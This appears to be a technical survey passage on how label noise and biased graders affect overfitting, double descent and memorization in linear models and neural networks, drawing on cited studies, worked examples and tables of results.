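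The choice of fit also affects whether extra features help. Muthukumar and colleagues found that interpolators that use as few features as possible, such as the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, overfit noise badly even when many features are available. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the benign result to fits that minimize norms other than the Euclidean norm, including every $\ell_p$ norm with a fixed $p$ above one. That range excludes the sum of absolute weights, which is the case $p = 1$.

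### What the tail does to the signal

The student doesn't know which part of a label is noise, so the tail absorbs some of the signal too. When the tail has a high effective rank, its contribution to $XX^\top$ is close to $T$ times the identity matrix. The formula for $\hat\theta$ in the high-variance directions then matches *ridge regression*, in which a statistician deliberately adds a penalty on large weights, with a penalty of size $T$. In a direction with variance $\lambda$, the student keeps roughly this fraction of the true weight:

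$$\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda + T}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 1$ and $T = 10$, the student keeps 99% of the weight. The worked example held the total variance of the tail, $T$, fixed because the student keeps less of the weight as $T$ grows. If each new tail direction instead had a variance of 0.01, 100,000 of them would make $T = 1{,}000$ and leave only half of the weight, and a million would leave 9%.

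Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, bound the resulting squared error, up to constants, by

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i(\theta_i^*)^2 + \left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{(\theta_i^*)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The left-hand sum is all of the signal in the tail, so the student learns essentially none of it. The right-hand sum is the error from shrinkage in the high-variance directions. The tail can regularize too much. Tsigler and Bartlett find that a *negative* ridge penalty may then improve predictions by undoing part of the shrinkage.

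A signal-processing example in Muthukumar and colleagues shows why reducing the harm from noise can also weaken the signal. The features are waves of different frequencies, and the labels are readings at $n$ evenly spaced points. A wave that completes $n$ extra cycles over the interval has the same value as the original at every reading, so both fit the labels equally well. With $p$ features, each wave belongs to a group of $p/n$ waves that match at every reading, and the smallest-norm fit divides its weight evenly among them. This reduces the harm from noise to $s\,n/p$, but it also leaves only $n/p$ of the true weight on the right wave. The fit can preserve the signal if the true wave's scale is large enough to outweigh the rest of its group combined, which is the same comparison of $n\lambda$ with $T$ as in the formula above.

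If all the features have equal variance, adding more of them eventually removes the noise and the signal together. Let $\|\theta^*\|^2$ be the strength of the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that the squared error approaches

$$\|\theta^*\|^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \frac{s}{p/n-1}.$$

With 100 features per example, the noise adds about $0.01s$ to the error, but the student misses 99% of the signal, so it does little better than always predicting zero. *Task Shift* (2025) describes this weakening of the signal, rather than overfitting noise, as the classical shortcoming of smallest-norm solutions. Overfitting is "benign" here relative to the best-tuned ridge regression. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that when $k$ is small and $R_k$ is large compared with $n$, the interpolating student does nearly as well as that regression,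 whether or not either can learn the target.

Additional features help a linear student more if they contain information, so whether a larger student is better depends on what those features measure. In another model that Hastie and colleagues study, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying quantities. Adding features makes those quantities easier to estimate, and for natural settings of the model the error keeps falling. The high-variance directions grow along with the tail, so the student keeps its signal.

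### A systematic error in the same model

Now suppose the grader has a bias as well as random errors, such as giving extra points for length. If the bonus is a linear function of the features, with weights $b$, the labels are $y = X(\theta^* + b) + \varepsilon$. Substituting them into the formula for the smallest-norm fit gives

$$\hat\theta = P(\theta^* + b) + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon, \qquad P = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X.$$

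The matrix $P$ projects onto the span of the training inputs, so it keeps the part of a weight vector that is a weighted sum of those inputs and discards the rest. For an unbiased supervisor, Hastie and colleagues show that the student's average weights are $P\theta^*$. If the supervisor is biased, the bias is added to $\theta^*$ before $P$ is applied. Only the random errors enter the term that many tail directions can dilute.

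Suppose a grader gives five extra points for each standard deviation of length, and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of five points. Each kind of mistake adds 25 to the average squared error of the labels. If length is one of the ten high-variance directions in the worked example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $T = 10$, the student learns a length bonus of about 4.95 points per standard deviation.

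| Tail directions | Squared error from random mistakes | Squared error from the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 25 | just under 25 |
| 100,000 | about 0.5 | just under 25 |

Extra dimensions remove nearly all of the harm from random mistakes but leave the bias unchanged. The theorem on benign overfitting is consistent with this, because it defines $\theta^*$ as the best linear predictor of the *labels*. For a biased grader, that predictor is the truth plus the bias, and the theorem describes how close the student gets to that predictor.

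The student would inherit much less of the bias if length were a tail direction. With 100,000 tail directions, it keeps only about 1% of any weight on one of them. The same fraction applies to $\theta^*$ and $b$, so a student whose features barely register length would learn almost none of the bias, but also almost nothing true about length. In a larger model that represents length more strongly, length would no longer be a tail direction, and the model would inherit the bias almost in full. The smallest-norm rule favours patterns in high-variance directions, whether or not they are correct.

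Comparing several trained students wouldn't reveal the problem. Nikolaou proposes choosing between interpolating students by measuring how much each one's predictions on new inputs change when it is trained on different samples. This requires no extra labels and works well when the harm comes from absorbed noise, but Nikolaou reports that it can fail when the label noise is asymmetric. Students of the length grader would be an extreme case, since they all make the same errors.

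Some theorems do cover errors that are correlated with the inputs, but they need extra assumptions. Tsuda and Imaizumi (2023), in *Benign Overfitting of Non-Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression with Correlated Noise*, assume that part of the variation in the inputs comes from *instrumental variables*, which affect the inputs but are unrelated to the supervisor's errors. They prove that a smallest-norm student can become accurate on that part of the variation. In their simplest case, the directions that come from the instruments are at right angles to those that carry the correlated errors, and they measure accuracy only along the first group. The student could therefore still reproduce the supervisor's whole bias, but the result shows that the bias need not spread to directions where the supervisor is reliable.

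### Pass-or-fail labels

The same calculation applies to the mis-clicker and the length grader from earlier if we write a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. Suppose the student finds the smallest-norm fit to these numbers and passes a new answer when it predicts a positive number. Let correctness and length both be high-variance features, alongside a constant.

The mis-clicker's labels for right answers average $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, with a variance of 0.36. The student's predictions for new right answers will also centre on about 0.8, but they will vary much less if the tail is large. The student misjudges a right answer only when the absorbed noise pushes its prediction below zero.

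For the length grader, let $c$ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The best linear approximation to this grader's labels is $0.8c + \ell$, which leaves a variance of 0.16 unexplained. A long wrong answer scores $-0.8 + 1 = 0.2$, so it narrowly passes. The approximate figures below treat the scatter as normally distributed, use the exact tail values from the earlier table, and ignore the slight shrinkage.

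| Tail directions | New answers misjudged after training on the mis-clicker's labels | Long wrong answers passed after training on the length grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 9% | about 69% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | about 92% |
| 100,000 | almost none | over 99.9% |

When the tail is short, absorbed noise leads the student to correctly reject some long wrong answers by chance. As the tail grows, these chance rejections disappear and the student copies the length grader's mistake more reliably, even though the same change filters out the mis-clicker's errors.

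The mis-clicker column also shows that classification tolerates more prediction error than regression, because only the sign of the prediction matters. A student that shrinks a prediction from 0.8 to 0.4 still classifies the example correctly if the noise is too small to flip the sign.

Developers usually train classifiers with *logistic loss*, the two-label version of cross-entropy, rather than by fitting the numbers +1 and −1. When a linear rule can fit every label, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the *maximum-margin classifier*, the rule that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. This rule is given by the smallest weight vector $w$ for which $\tilde y_j\,w^\top x_j \ge 1$ on every training example $j$. In many high-dimensional problems, every training example lies exactly on the margin, so the solution is again the smallest-norm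 fit to the +1 and −1 labels.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, study this classifier on two clouds of points, one for each class, where the supervisor flips each label with a fixed probability below one half. They prove that overfitting can be benign under much weaker assumptions than earlier work needed. The inputs don't need similar lengths or particularly light tails, as long as the differences between each input and the centre of its class are nearly at right angles to one another. This is the fingerprint property again, and high dimension makes it likely. A follow-up, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025), finds that extra conditions apply when the classifier also has a constant term, which lets it favour one class by default.

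Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, find that moving the two classes further apart reduces the harm from flipped labels only up to a point. For very well separated classes, their guarantee stops depending on the separation and requires the same conditions on the tail as linear regression. The mis-clicker example suggests why. Once the student can clearly see whether an answer is right, the average label is 0.8 and more separation can't raise it, but the tail still has to absorb every flip.

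The smallest-norm and maximum-margin solutions can differ when a few directions have high variance, as in the grading example. For this case, Tsigler and colleagues summarize a 2022 result by Shamir that if the tails of the inputs are nearly at right angles and equal in length, the maximum-margin classifier effectively minimizes the *hinge loss*, a penalty on examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, using the high-variance directions alone. The length grader's labels fit the linear rule "$c + 2\ell$ is positive" with zero hinge loss. This rule passes every answer that is right or long, so the student would reproduce the grader's error in full without using the tail.

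Both groups' theorems assume that every input's label is equally likely to be flipped. In Nikolaou's example, the rate varies by input but never exceeds 20%, so the correct label is always the more common one.

### From linear models to neural networks

A very wide neural network can behave almost like a linear model if training changes its parameters only slightly. Hastie and colleagues explain that in this "lazy" regime, each feature is the sensitivity of the network's output to one of its initial parameters, and gradient descent again leads to a smallest-norm fit. But the guarantees don't carry over directly. Bartlett and colleagues point out that these features violate their assumption of independent components, and they call the setting somewhat unrealistic.

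The linear theory's larger omission is that most networks learn their features. In the theory, the inputs alone determine which directions have high variance. A network adjusts its internal features to fit the labels, including the wrong ones, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves. A feature that starts with low variance, such as whether an answer cites sources, could gain variance during training because it helps predict the supervisor's mistakes.

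## How label noise affects neural networks as they grow wider

Neural networks that fit every wrong label usually repeat some of the noise on new inputs, even when the training set is very large. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, flipped some of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a Wide ResNet, a common kind of image-recognition network, to separate photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles. They measured its error against the correct labels. In this and their other classification experiments, the error settled above zero as the training set grew, at a level that rose roughly one for one with the flip rate. Flipping 20% of the labels led to wrong answers on roughly 20% of new inputs.

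An interpolating network has the same error rate as a student that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. The network may therefore be doing something similar, with each wrong label determining the predictions in a region of about average size around the mislabelled example.

### Three kinds of overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify training methods by what happens to the expected error $R_n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error any predictor could achieve. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes, so random guessing gives an error of $1-1/K$.

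| Type | Limit of classification error | Limit of squared error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R^*$ | $R^*$ | Networks stopped early; a vote among a slowly growing number of neighbours |
| Tempered | Between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$ | Above $R^*$ but finite | Interpolating networks; copying the single nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | $1-1/K$ | Infinite | Regression with exactly as many parameters as examples |

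For kernel regression, which is linear regression on a very large and often infinite set of features, they could calculate which case applies. Suppose there is no penalty on large weights, the supervisor's random errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the $i$-th largest feature variance falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ above 1. The squared error on new noisy scores then approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$. A perfect student would have an error of $\sigma^2$, so fitting the noise adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but it matches their simulations well.

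The result also covers networks so wide that training barely changes their features. For ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, $\alpha$ is about $(d+1)/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the network's inputs. The extra error is therefore about $\sigma^2/d$. This is small for high-dimensional inputs but doesn't vanish as data accumulate, so infinite width alone doesn't make overfitting benign.

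Stopping training early works much better. Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers. When they stopped training at the best moment, the networks approached zero error as the training set grew, even with a sizable share of wrong labels. The same networks quickly showed the tempered pattern when trained until they fitted every label.

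### Why the dimension of the inputs matters

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) proves that the same kind of network can show either tempered or benign overfitting. In the paper's task, the correct label is always +1, the supervisor flips a share $p$ of the labels to −1, and a two-layer ReLU network fits every label.

In one dimension, the training examples are points on a line, and a wrong −1 usually sits between two correct +1s. If training reaches a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, the network's output runs in a straight line from −1 at the wrong point to +1 at each neighbour. It crosses zero halfway, so the network misclassifies new points in the half of each gap nearest the wrong point. The error rate on new points is therefore proportional to $p$. Under a weaker assumption about where training ends, the error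 rate is proven only to lie between constant multiples of $p^5$ and $\sqrt p$.

In high dimensions, randomly chosen inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can fit a wrong label with little effect on its outputs for other inputs. If $p$ is small enough and the network is close to the maximum-margin solution, the error falls exponentially with the dimension once the dimension exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples. The proof relies on the constant terms inside the network, which come to encode the majority label. Without them, a network with two hidden units misclassifies at least half of all new inputs if the training set contains even one wrong label.

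Real data sets fall between these extremes. In experiments with 500 and 2,000 examples, Kornowski and colleagues saw a gradual change from tempered to benign overfitting as the dimension rose, although noise rates near one half still hurt performance at the highest dimensions tested. Networks with 50 and with 3,000 hidden units had nearly the same error, so on this simple task extra width did not help once the network could fit the labels.

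### Errors on one kind of input

Interpolating networks can also reproduce a supervisor's mistakes on one kind of input while classifying the others correctly. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted the ten CIFAR-10 classes into animals and objects, then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the labels wrong. They trained a Wide ResNet until it fitted every label. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its classification of other animals was largely unaffected. The training labels were only "animal" or "object", so the network must have learned to pick out cats from the images.

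These errors are systematic, but the supervisor labels 70% of cats correctly, so a student that had unlimited data and always gave the more common label would get all of them right. The interpolating network behaves more like a student that samples from the label frequencies, even though it always gives its top answer. Similarly, a network that fits every label from a grader who passes 30% of long wrong answers should pass about 30% of them.

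Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that interpolating classifiers match the label frequencies in this way for every group of inputs they can distinguish. They found the pattern in neural networks, kernel methods and decision trees, but proved it only for the nearest-neighbour student. They don't expect the problem to disappear if data and model size grow together, as long as the models keep interpolating.

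However, two networks trained on separate samples seem to make partly different mistakes. The paper's second conjecture is that such networks agree with each other about as often as either agrees with the test labels. Independent sampling would produce this pattern. Two samplers that each label 70% of cats as animals agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of them, and each also agrees with 58% of fresh labels from the same supervisor. If the conjecture holds, a vote among several separately trained networks should correct many of the mistakes about cats, as a vote among independent labelers would.

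### Wider networks when training runs too long

The number of parameters matters more in a theorem by Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*. Each input in their model is

$$x = y\mu + \epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), $\mu$ points from one class towards the other, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ directions. The supervisor flips each label with probability $\rho$. The student is a linear classifier with $p$ weights, trained on $n$ examples, and the ratio $r = p/n$ stays fixed at some value above 1 as both grow. The theorem also assumes that $\|\mu\|/\sigma$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the classes are well separated.

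Training with logistic loss again leads to the maximum-margin classifier. If the labels are all correct, its error on new inputs shrinks to zero at least as fast as some power of $1/n$. If the supervisor flips some of them, the error, measured against the correct labels, is at least

$$\min\left\{\Phi(-2),\ \frac{\rho}{c\,r}\,e^{-c\,r/\rho}\right\}$$

for every $n$, where $c$ is a constant and $\Phi(-2)$ is about 2.3%. As in linear regression, more data cannot remove this error if the number of parameters only keeps pace with the number of examples.

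Early stopping avoids the harm from fitting wrong labels. With small enough steps, the error is again at most a power of $1/n$ at some point during the first pass through the data. After one such pass, the classifier is roughly the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The flipped labels cancel part of the signal along $\mu$, but the rest adds up across examples, while the random variation in the inputs largely averages out. The classifier loses this advantage later, when it has to fit each wrong label individually.

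The lower bound falls as $r$ rises, which suggests that wider models should suffer less from interpolation. But the true error could stay well above the bound, so Wen and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomly flipped. They trained a 16-layer Wide ResNet at seven widths, the widest four times as wide as the narrowest, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Final accuracy rose with width, with the largest gains among the narrower networks. The best accuracy each network reached during training hardly changed with width.

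In this experiment, width mostly reduced the harm from training for too long. A developer who had enough correct labels to recognize the best epoch would have gained almost nothing from a wider network. But that harm was large. With between 10% and 60% of labels flipped, a standard ResNet's accuracy rose during training and then fell sharply, and it fell more steeply at higher noise rates.

The paper also offers label noise as an explanation for a difference between two standard data sets. A ResNet trained for 200 epochs fit all of the original CIFAR-10 labels without doing worse. But a larger ResNet trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs, rather than the usual 90, had its lowest test loss partway through training. ImageNet has about a million images, many with wrong or ambiguous labels, and the network had only about ten times as many parameters. This comparison is only suggestive because the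 two data sets differ in many other ways, but adding wrong labels to CIFAR-10 did cause the same kind of decline in performance.

### Double descent

As a very small network grows wider, its error on new inputs often falls, then rises, then falls again. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*. The error tends to peak near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the network can only just fit every training label.

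A small example shows why a wrong label does so much harm there. Suppose two training answers have features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Both deserve a score of 5, but the supervisor gives the first a 6. A third answer with features (1, 1) also deserves a 5.

- A student that uses only the first feature averages the two scores and predicts 5.5 for the third answer.
- A student that uses both features has exactly one perfect fit, with weights (5.5, 5). The tiny difference between the training answers must account for a whole point, so the second weight is large and the third answer gets 10.5.
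- If each training answer also has a feature of its own, which is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, the smallest-norm fit puts most of the extra point there. The mistake then moves the prediction for the third answer by only about 0.4.

At the threshold, the student can fit the mistake, but in only one way. The linear regression formula from the previous section, $s/(p/n-1)$, shows the same sensitivity to noise: it is proportional to the noise variance $s$ and grows without limit as $p$ falls towards $n$. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to neural networks. Near the threshold, the training loss becomes almost flat in some direction of parameter space, and the resulting error is proportional to the noise level. Regularization can shrink or remove the peak because a suitable penalty on large weights limits how far the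 parameters can move in that direction.

The experiments mostly agree. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) shows double descent with ResNets on CIFAR-10 at noise rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. It reports that the peak in test error grew with the noise and moved towards larger networks, because fitting more wrong labels takes more parameters. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also reports a peak that rises with the share of wrong labels. But double descent is not universal, since *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found no peak for simple fully connected networks on MNIST with correct labels.

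Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, studied how the networks fit wrong labels. They trained convolutional networks of 64 widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, then compared the loss on each training image with the loss on slightly altered copies of it. Near the threshold, the loss changed sharply between the two, especially for wrongly labelled images. The widest networks confidently gave copies of those images the same wrong labels.

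This result fits the tempered pattern, in which a wrong label affects a region around its example. It differs from the common picture, in which a large model confines each wrong label to a narrow spike. The copies closely resembled the training images, so the measurement does not show how far the error extends to new photographs.

Another experiment in the same paper concentrated the errors in 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with 80% of the labels in each corrupted. For the other 80 classes, the test error again rose to a peak and then fell as the networks grew. For the corrupted classes, the error did not fall a second time. The largest networks fitted the labels just as smoothly in those classes, but smoothness did not help because most of the labels were wrong.

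### When wider networks do worse

Extra width can also make the trained network worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that when there is a lot of label noise relative to the amount of data, the loss on new inputs can rise again in the widest networks, after the usual double descent. They call this rise the *final ascent*.

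Their theory uses a linear network with two layers. The first layer computes $p$ random combinations of the $d$ inputs and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer, with a penalty on large weights. The number of examples per input dimension, $n/d$, tends to infinity, while the noise-to-sample ratio $\kappa = \sigma^2/(n/d)$ and the relative width $p/d$ stay fixed. In this limit the expected squared error simplifies to

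$$\text{average of}\left(\frac{\lambda_0}{s+\lambda_0}\right)^2 + \kappa\cdot\text{average of}\left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda_0}\right)^2.$$

The averages run over the $d$ input directions. $s$ is how strongly the first layer passes on a direction, and $\lambda_0$ is the size of the penalty relative to the amount of data. The student keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda_0)$ of what the labels imply about each direction. The left-hand term is the error from the signal the student misses, and the right-hand term is the variance from the supervisor's random errors.

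Widening the network increases $s$, so the student misses less of the signal but keeps more of the noise. The table gives the total error for several cases, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Width, $p/d$ | Little noise ($\kappa=0.1$), weak penalty ($\lambda_0=0.05$) | Much noise ($\kappa=1$), weak penalty ($\lambda_0=0.05$) | Much noise ($\kappa=1$), stronger penalty ($\lambda_0=0.5$) |
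|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Widening the network does almost no harm when there is little label noise. When there is a lot, a moderate width works best, and a very wide network does no better than always predicting zero. The stronger penalty makes the rise in error beyond the best width more pronounced, because it helps moderately wide networks much more than the widest one. More data reduces $\kappa$, which moves the student towards the left-hand column.

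The rise depends on keeping the penalty fixed. As the first layer computes more features, the same penalty has less effect on the student. In a very wide network, $s$ is close to $p/d$, so a penalty that grows in proportion to width keeps its effect. Setting $\lambda_0 = \kappa p/d$ gives an error of $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.5 in the noisy case, which is lower than every noisy entry in the table. In this model, the best student is therefore a wide network with a well-chosen penalty.

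Xue and colleagues also tested real networks: two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, and ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table lists some of their results. Class-dependent noise here means relabelling some classes as a similar one, such as cats as dogs.

| Data | Noise | Other settings | Final ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of CIFAR-10 | 20% random | Penalty 0.0005 | No |
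| One fifth of CIFAR-10 | 20% random | Penalty 0.001 | Yes |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 40% random | Penalty 0.0005 | No |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 30% class-dependent | Penalty 0.0005 | Yes |
| One fifth of CIFAR-10 | 60% random | Penalty 0.001 | No |
| One twentieth of CIFAR-10 | 60% random | Penalty 0.001 | Yes |
| Half of MNIST | 60% random | Penalty 0.001 | No |
| One twentieth of MNIST | 60% random | Penalty 0.001 | Yes |

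The top two rows use squared loss on CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-10 rows use cross-entropy, so the noise rates are not directly comparable between the two groups. Training methods designed for noisy labels did not prevent the rise. One of them, ELR, discourages a network from departing from its earlier predictions. With ELR, the final ascent still appeared on the full CIFAR-10 dataset at 40% random noise. One proposed explanation is that such methods act like strong regularization and mainly help networks of moderate width.

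Removing connections at random can also help. In these experiments, wide networks with few trainable weights had a lower loss than dense ones when there was enough label noise. This also held for a data set of car photographs from the web, where about 29% or 71% of the labels were wrong because of natural errors rather than changes made by the experimenters.

Most of these results concern test loss rather than accuracy. Loss can rise because a network becomes more confident in the same wrong answers, so a final ascent in loss does not always mean more mistakes.

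### A rule hidden under wrong labels

Wider networks did better in a recent study where the correct answers follow an exact rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The networks had between 17 and 4,097 hidden units and trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, for 200,000 epochs in most runs. Liu and Lu chose each wrong label at random from the 112 incorrect answers.

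Double descent appeared with several training algorithms, activation functions and kinds of arithmetic. Once a network was wide enough to fit every label, further widening generally improved its accuracy on new pairs or left it unchanged. With quadratic and GeLU hidden units, accuracy eventually stopped rising with width. Stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, moved the interpolation threshold to larger networks.

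At 80% noise, the networks' answers to new sums were poor, yet their weights contained the correct rule. An exact solution for a network with quadratic units helps to explain how. Each hidden unit stores a wave for each of the two inputs $a$ and $b$ and another for the possible answer $c$, all with the same frequency $\omega$. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a wave in $a+b$, and multiplying it by the answer's wave produces

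$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

provided the starting points of the waves match. This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Other terms also appear, but they can cancel across units, and adding up many frequencies leaves a clear peak at the right answer.

The trained ReLU networks had weights close to this pattern, with other frequencies mixed in. Liu and Lu deleted all but the strongest frequency in each unit. The filtered networks were almost perfectly accurate on new sums, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The deleted frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong labels but were of little use on new sums. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a similar filter raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong training labels the network reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

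With 113 possible answers, 80% noise still leaves the correct answer far more common than any one wrong answer (20% of the labels versus about 0.7%). Each pair appears only once in training, so the network cannot find its correct answer by counting labels for that pair. But about 1,300 correct labels all support the same rule, and the roughly 5,100 wrong ones do not support any other rule.

Using the filter also required knowing what kind of rule to look for. When Liu and Lu instead kept the units that seemed most important, without using the wave pattern, accuracy improved much less. The rule and the exceptions were spread across many of the same units, so a developer who doesn't already know the form of the correct rule would have trouble extracting it this way.

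### Why the two results may differ

The final ascent and the arithmetic results could both be right, because the networks differ in their ability to store noisy labels separately from the rule. The linear network in Xue and colleagues' theory can only compute linear functions of its $d$ inputs, however wide it is. Extra width gives it no new directions in which to store the noise, so the noise changes the same weights that carry the signal. The ReLU networks in the arithmetic study can store the noisy labels in frequencies that the rule does not need.

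Liu and Lu found one case that supports this explanation. They made some networks treat the two inputs identically, so the networks always gave 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. These networks could not fit random errors that gave the two sums different labels, and their accuracy no longer improved steadily with width. When both orders had the same wrong label, the networks could fit the errors, and wider networks were again more accurate.

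This cannot be the whole explanation, because the image networks also had enough parameters to store exceptions. The amount of data relative to the difficulty of the task probably also matters. A single rule covers every sum, so each correct label provides evidence about all the others. A network trained on a twentieth of CIFAR-10 must learn what ten kinds of animal and vehicle look like from 2,500 photographs, and with 60% noise fewer than half of them have correct labels.

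Regularization may account for some of the remaining difference. In the arithmetic study, networks with stronger weight decay needed more width to fit the wrong labels. If the same is true of images, strong regularization may keep a moderately wide network from fitting many wrong labels that a wider one would fit. Some of the rising curves in Xue and colleagues' experiments could then be approaching the ordinary double-descent peak late, and would fall at widths they did not try. This would not explain the curves that had already passed one peak. An experiment on images with noisy labels that covered much larger widths, and chose the best regularization strength separately for each, could show whether the final ascent comes from width or from holding regularization fixed.

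## When during training wrong labels are learned, and how much room they take

The same network can filter out most of its supervisor's random errors early in training and fit nearly all of them later. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with about 670,000 parameters on MNIST digits after changing some of the labels to randomly chosen wrong digits. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network gave the correct digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images after five epochs (passes through the data). After 200 epochs, it gave the wrong label for 98% of them. The table shows averages over ten runs.

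| Wrong labels | Best accuracy on new digits | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when it had fitted half the wrong labels | Accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% |

By the end of training, accuracy on new digits had fallen to within six points of the share of correct labels, which again matches the tempered pattern.

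### Why shared patterns usually come first

Rolnick and colleagues suggested that correct labels reinforce one another in each training step, while random errors largely cancel. If a supervisor mislabels 20% of 1,000 images of the digit 4 at random, about 800 images push the network towards "4" and only about 22 towards each of the other digits. To fit one of the wrong labels, the network has to rely on features that distinguish that image from the other 999, and few other images push it to use those features.

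The linear model from earlier shows how large the difference in speed can be. It had 1,000 examples, a few directions with variance 1, and a tail of low-variance directions with total variance 10. Gradient descent learns patterns along the high-variance directions at a rate proportional to $n\lambda + T = 1{,}010$. It fits everything else, including most of the random errors, at a rate proportional to $T = 10$. By the time the student has learned 99% of a high-variance pattern, it has fitted only about 4.5% of the rest.

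If the grader also rewards length, and length is a high-variance direction, the student learns this bias as quickly as it learns anything true. Stopping training early would then remove random errors but keep the systematic bias toward length.

Baygorrea and Gomes's result agrees with reports by Arpit and colleagues (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2020) that networks tend to learn consistent structure first and fit wrong labels later. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured the difference in speed by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or entirely random ones. According to their fitted curves, a network with a very large training set would need to see each image about 10 times to fit 95% of the true labels and about 35 times to fit 95% of the random ones.

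The network needed to see each image fewer times when the training set was larger, even if the labels were random. It therefore does not store exceptions completely independently of one another, though the cause is unknown. Attri and Guth also found that 20 networks with different starting weights agreed on the random labels they had all memorized but gave confident, conflicting answers on new images. If each network had copied the label of the most similar training image, and all had used the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the new images too.

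Errors that follow a consistent pattern can be learned much sooner. In another experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit up. After one epoch, the network gave the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images. A network that answered one digit too high equally often overall, but could not tell mislabelled images from the rest, would have matched 19%. The network had therefore mostly learned to confuse each digit with the next, and had hardly begun to memorize individual mislabelled images.

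### When wrong labels come first

In the arithmetic study, by contrast, Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted wrong sums sooner than correct ones, at every width and with several training algorithms. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

They explain this by comparing how much each group of examples gains from a training step. Let $g_c$ be the sum of the gradients from the $N_c$ correctly labelled examples, and $g_n$ the sum from the $N_n$ wrongly labelled ones. A small step along the combined gradient reduces the average loss in each group in proportion to

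$$s_c = \frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}.$$

At the start of training, the two groups partly worked against each other, but both quantities were positive. Liu and Lu argue that each wrong label gets a stronger push because fewer of them share the gain. I'm not fully convinced, because having fewer wrong labels also makes $g_n$ smaller, so a small $N_n$ does not by itself make $s_n$ large.

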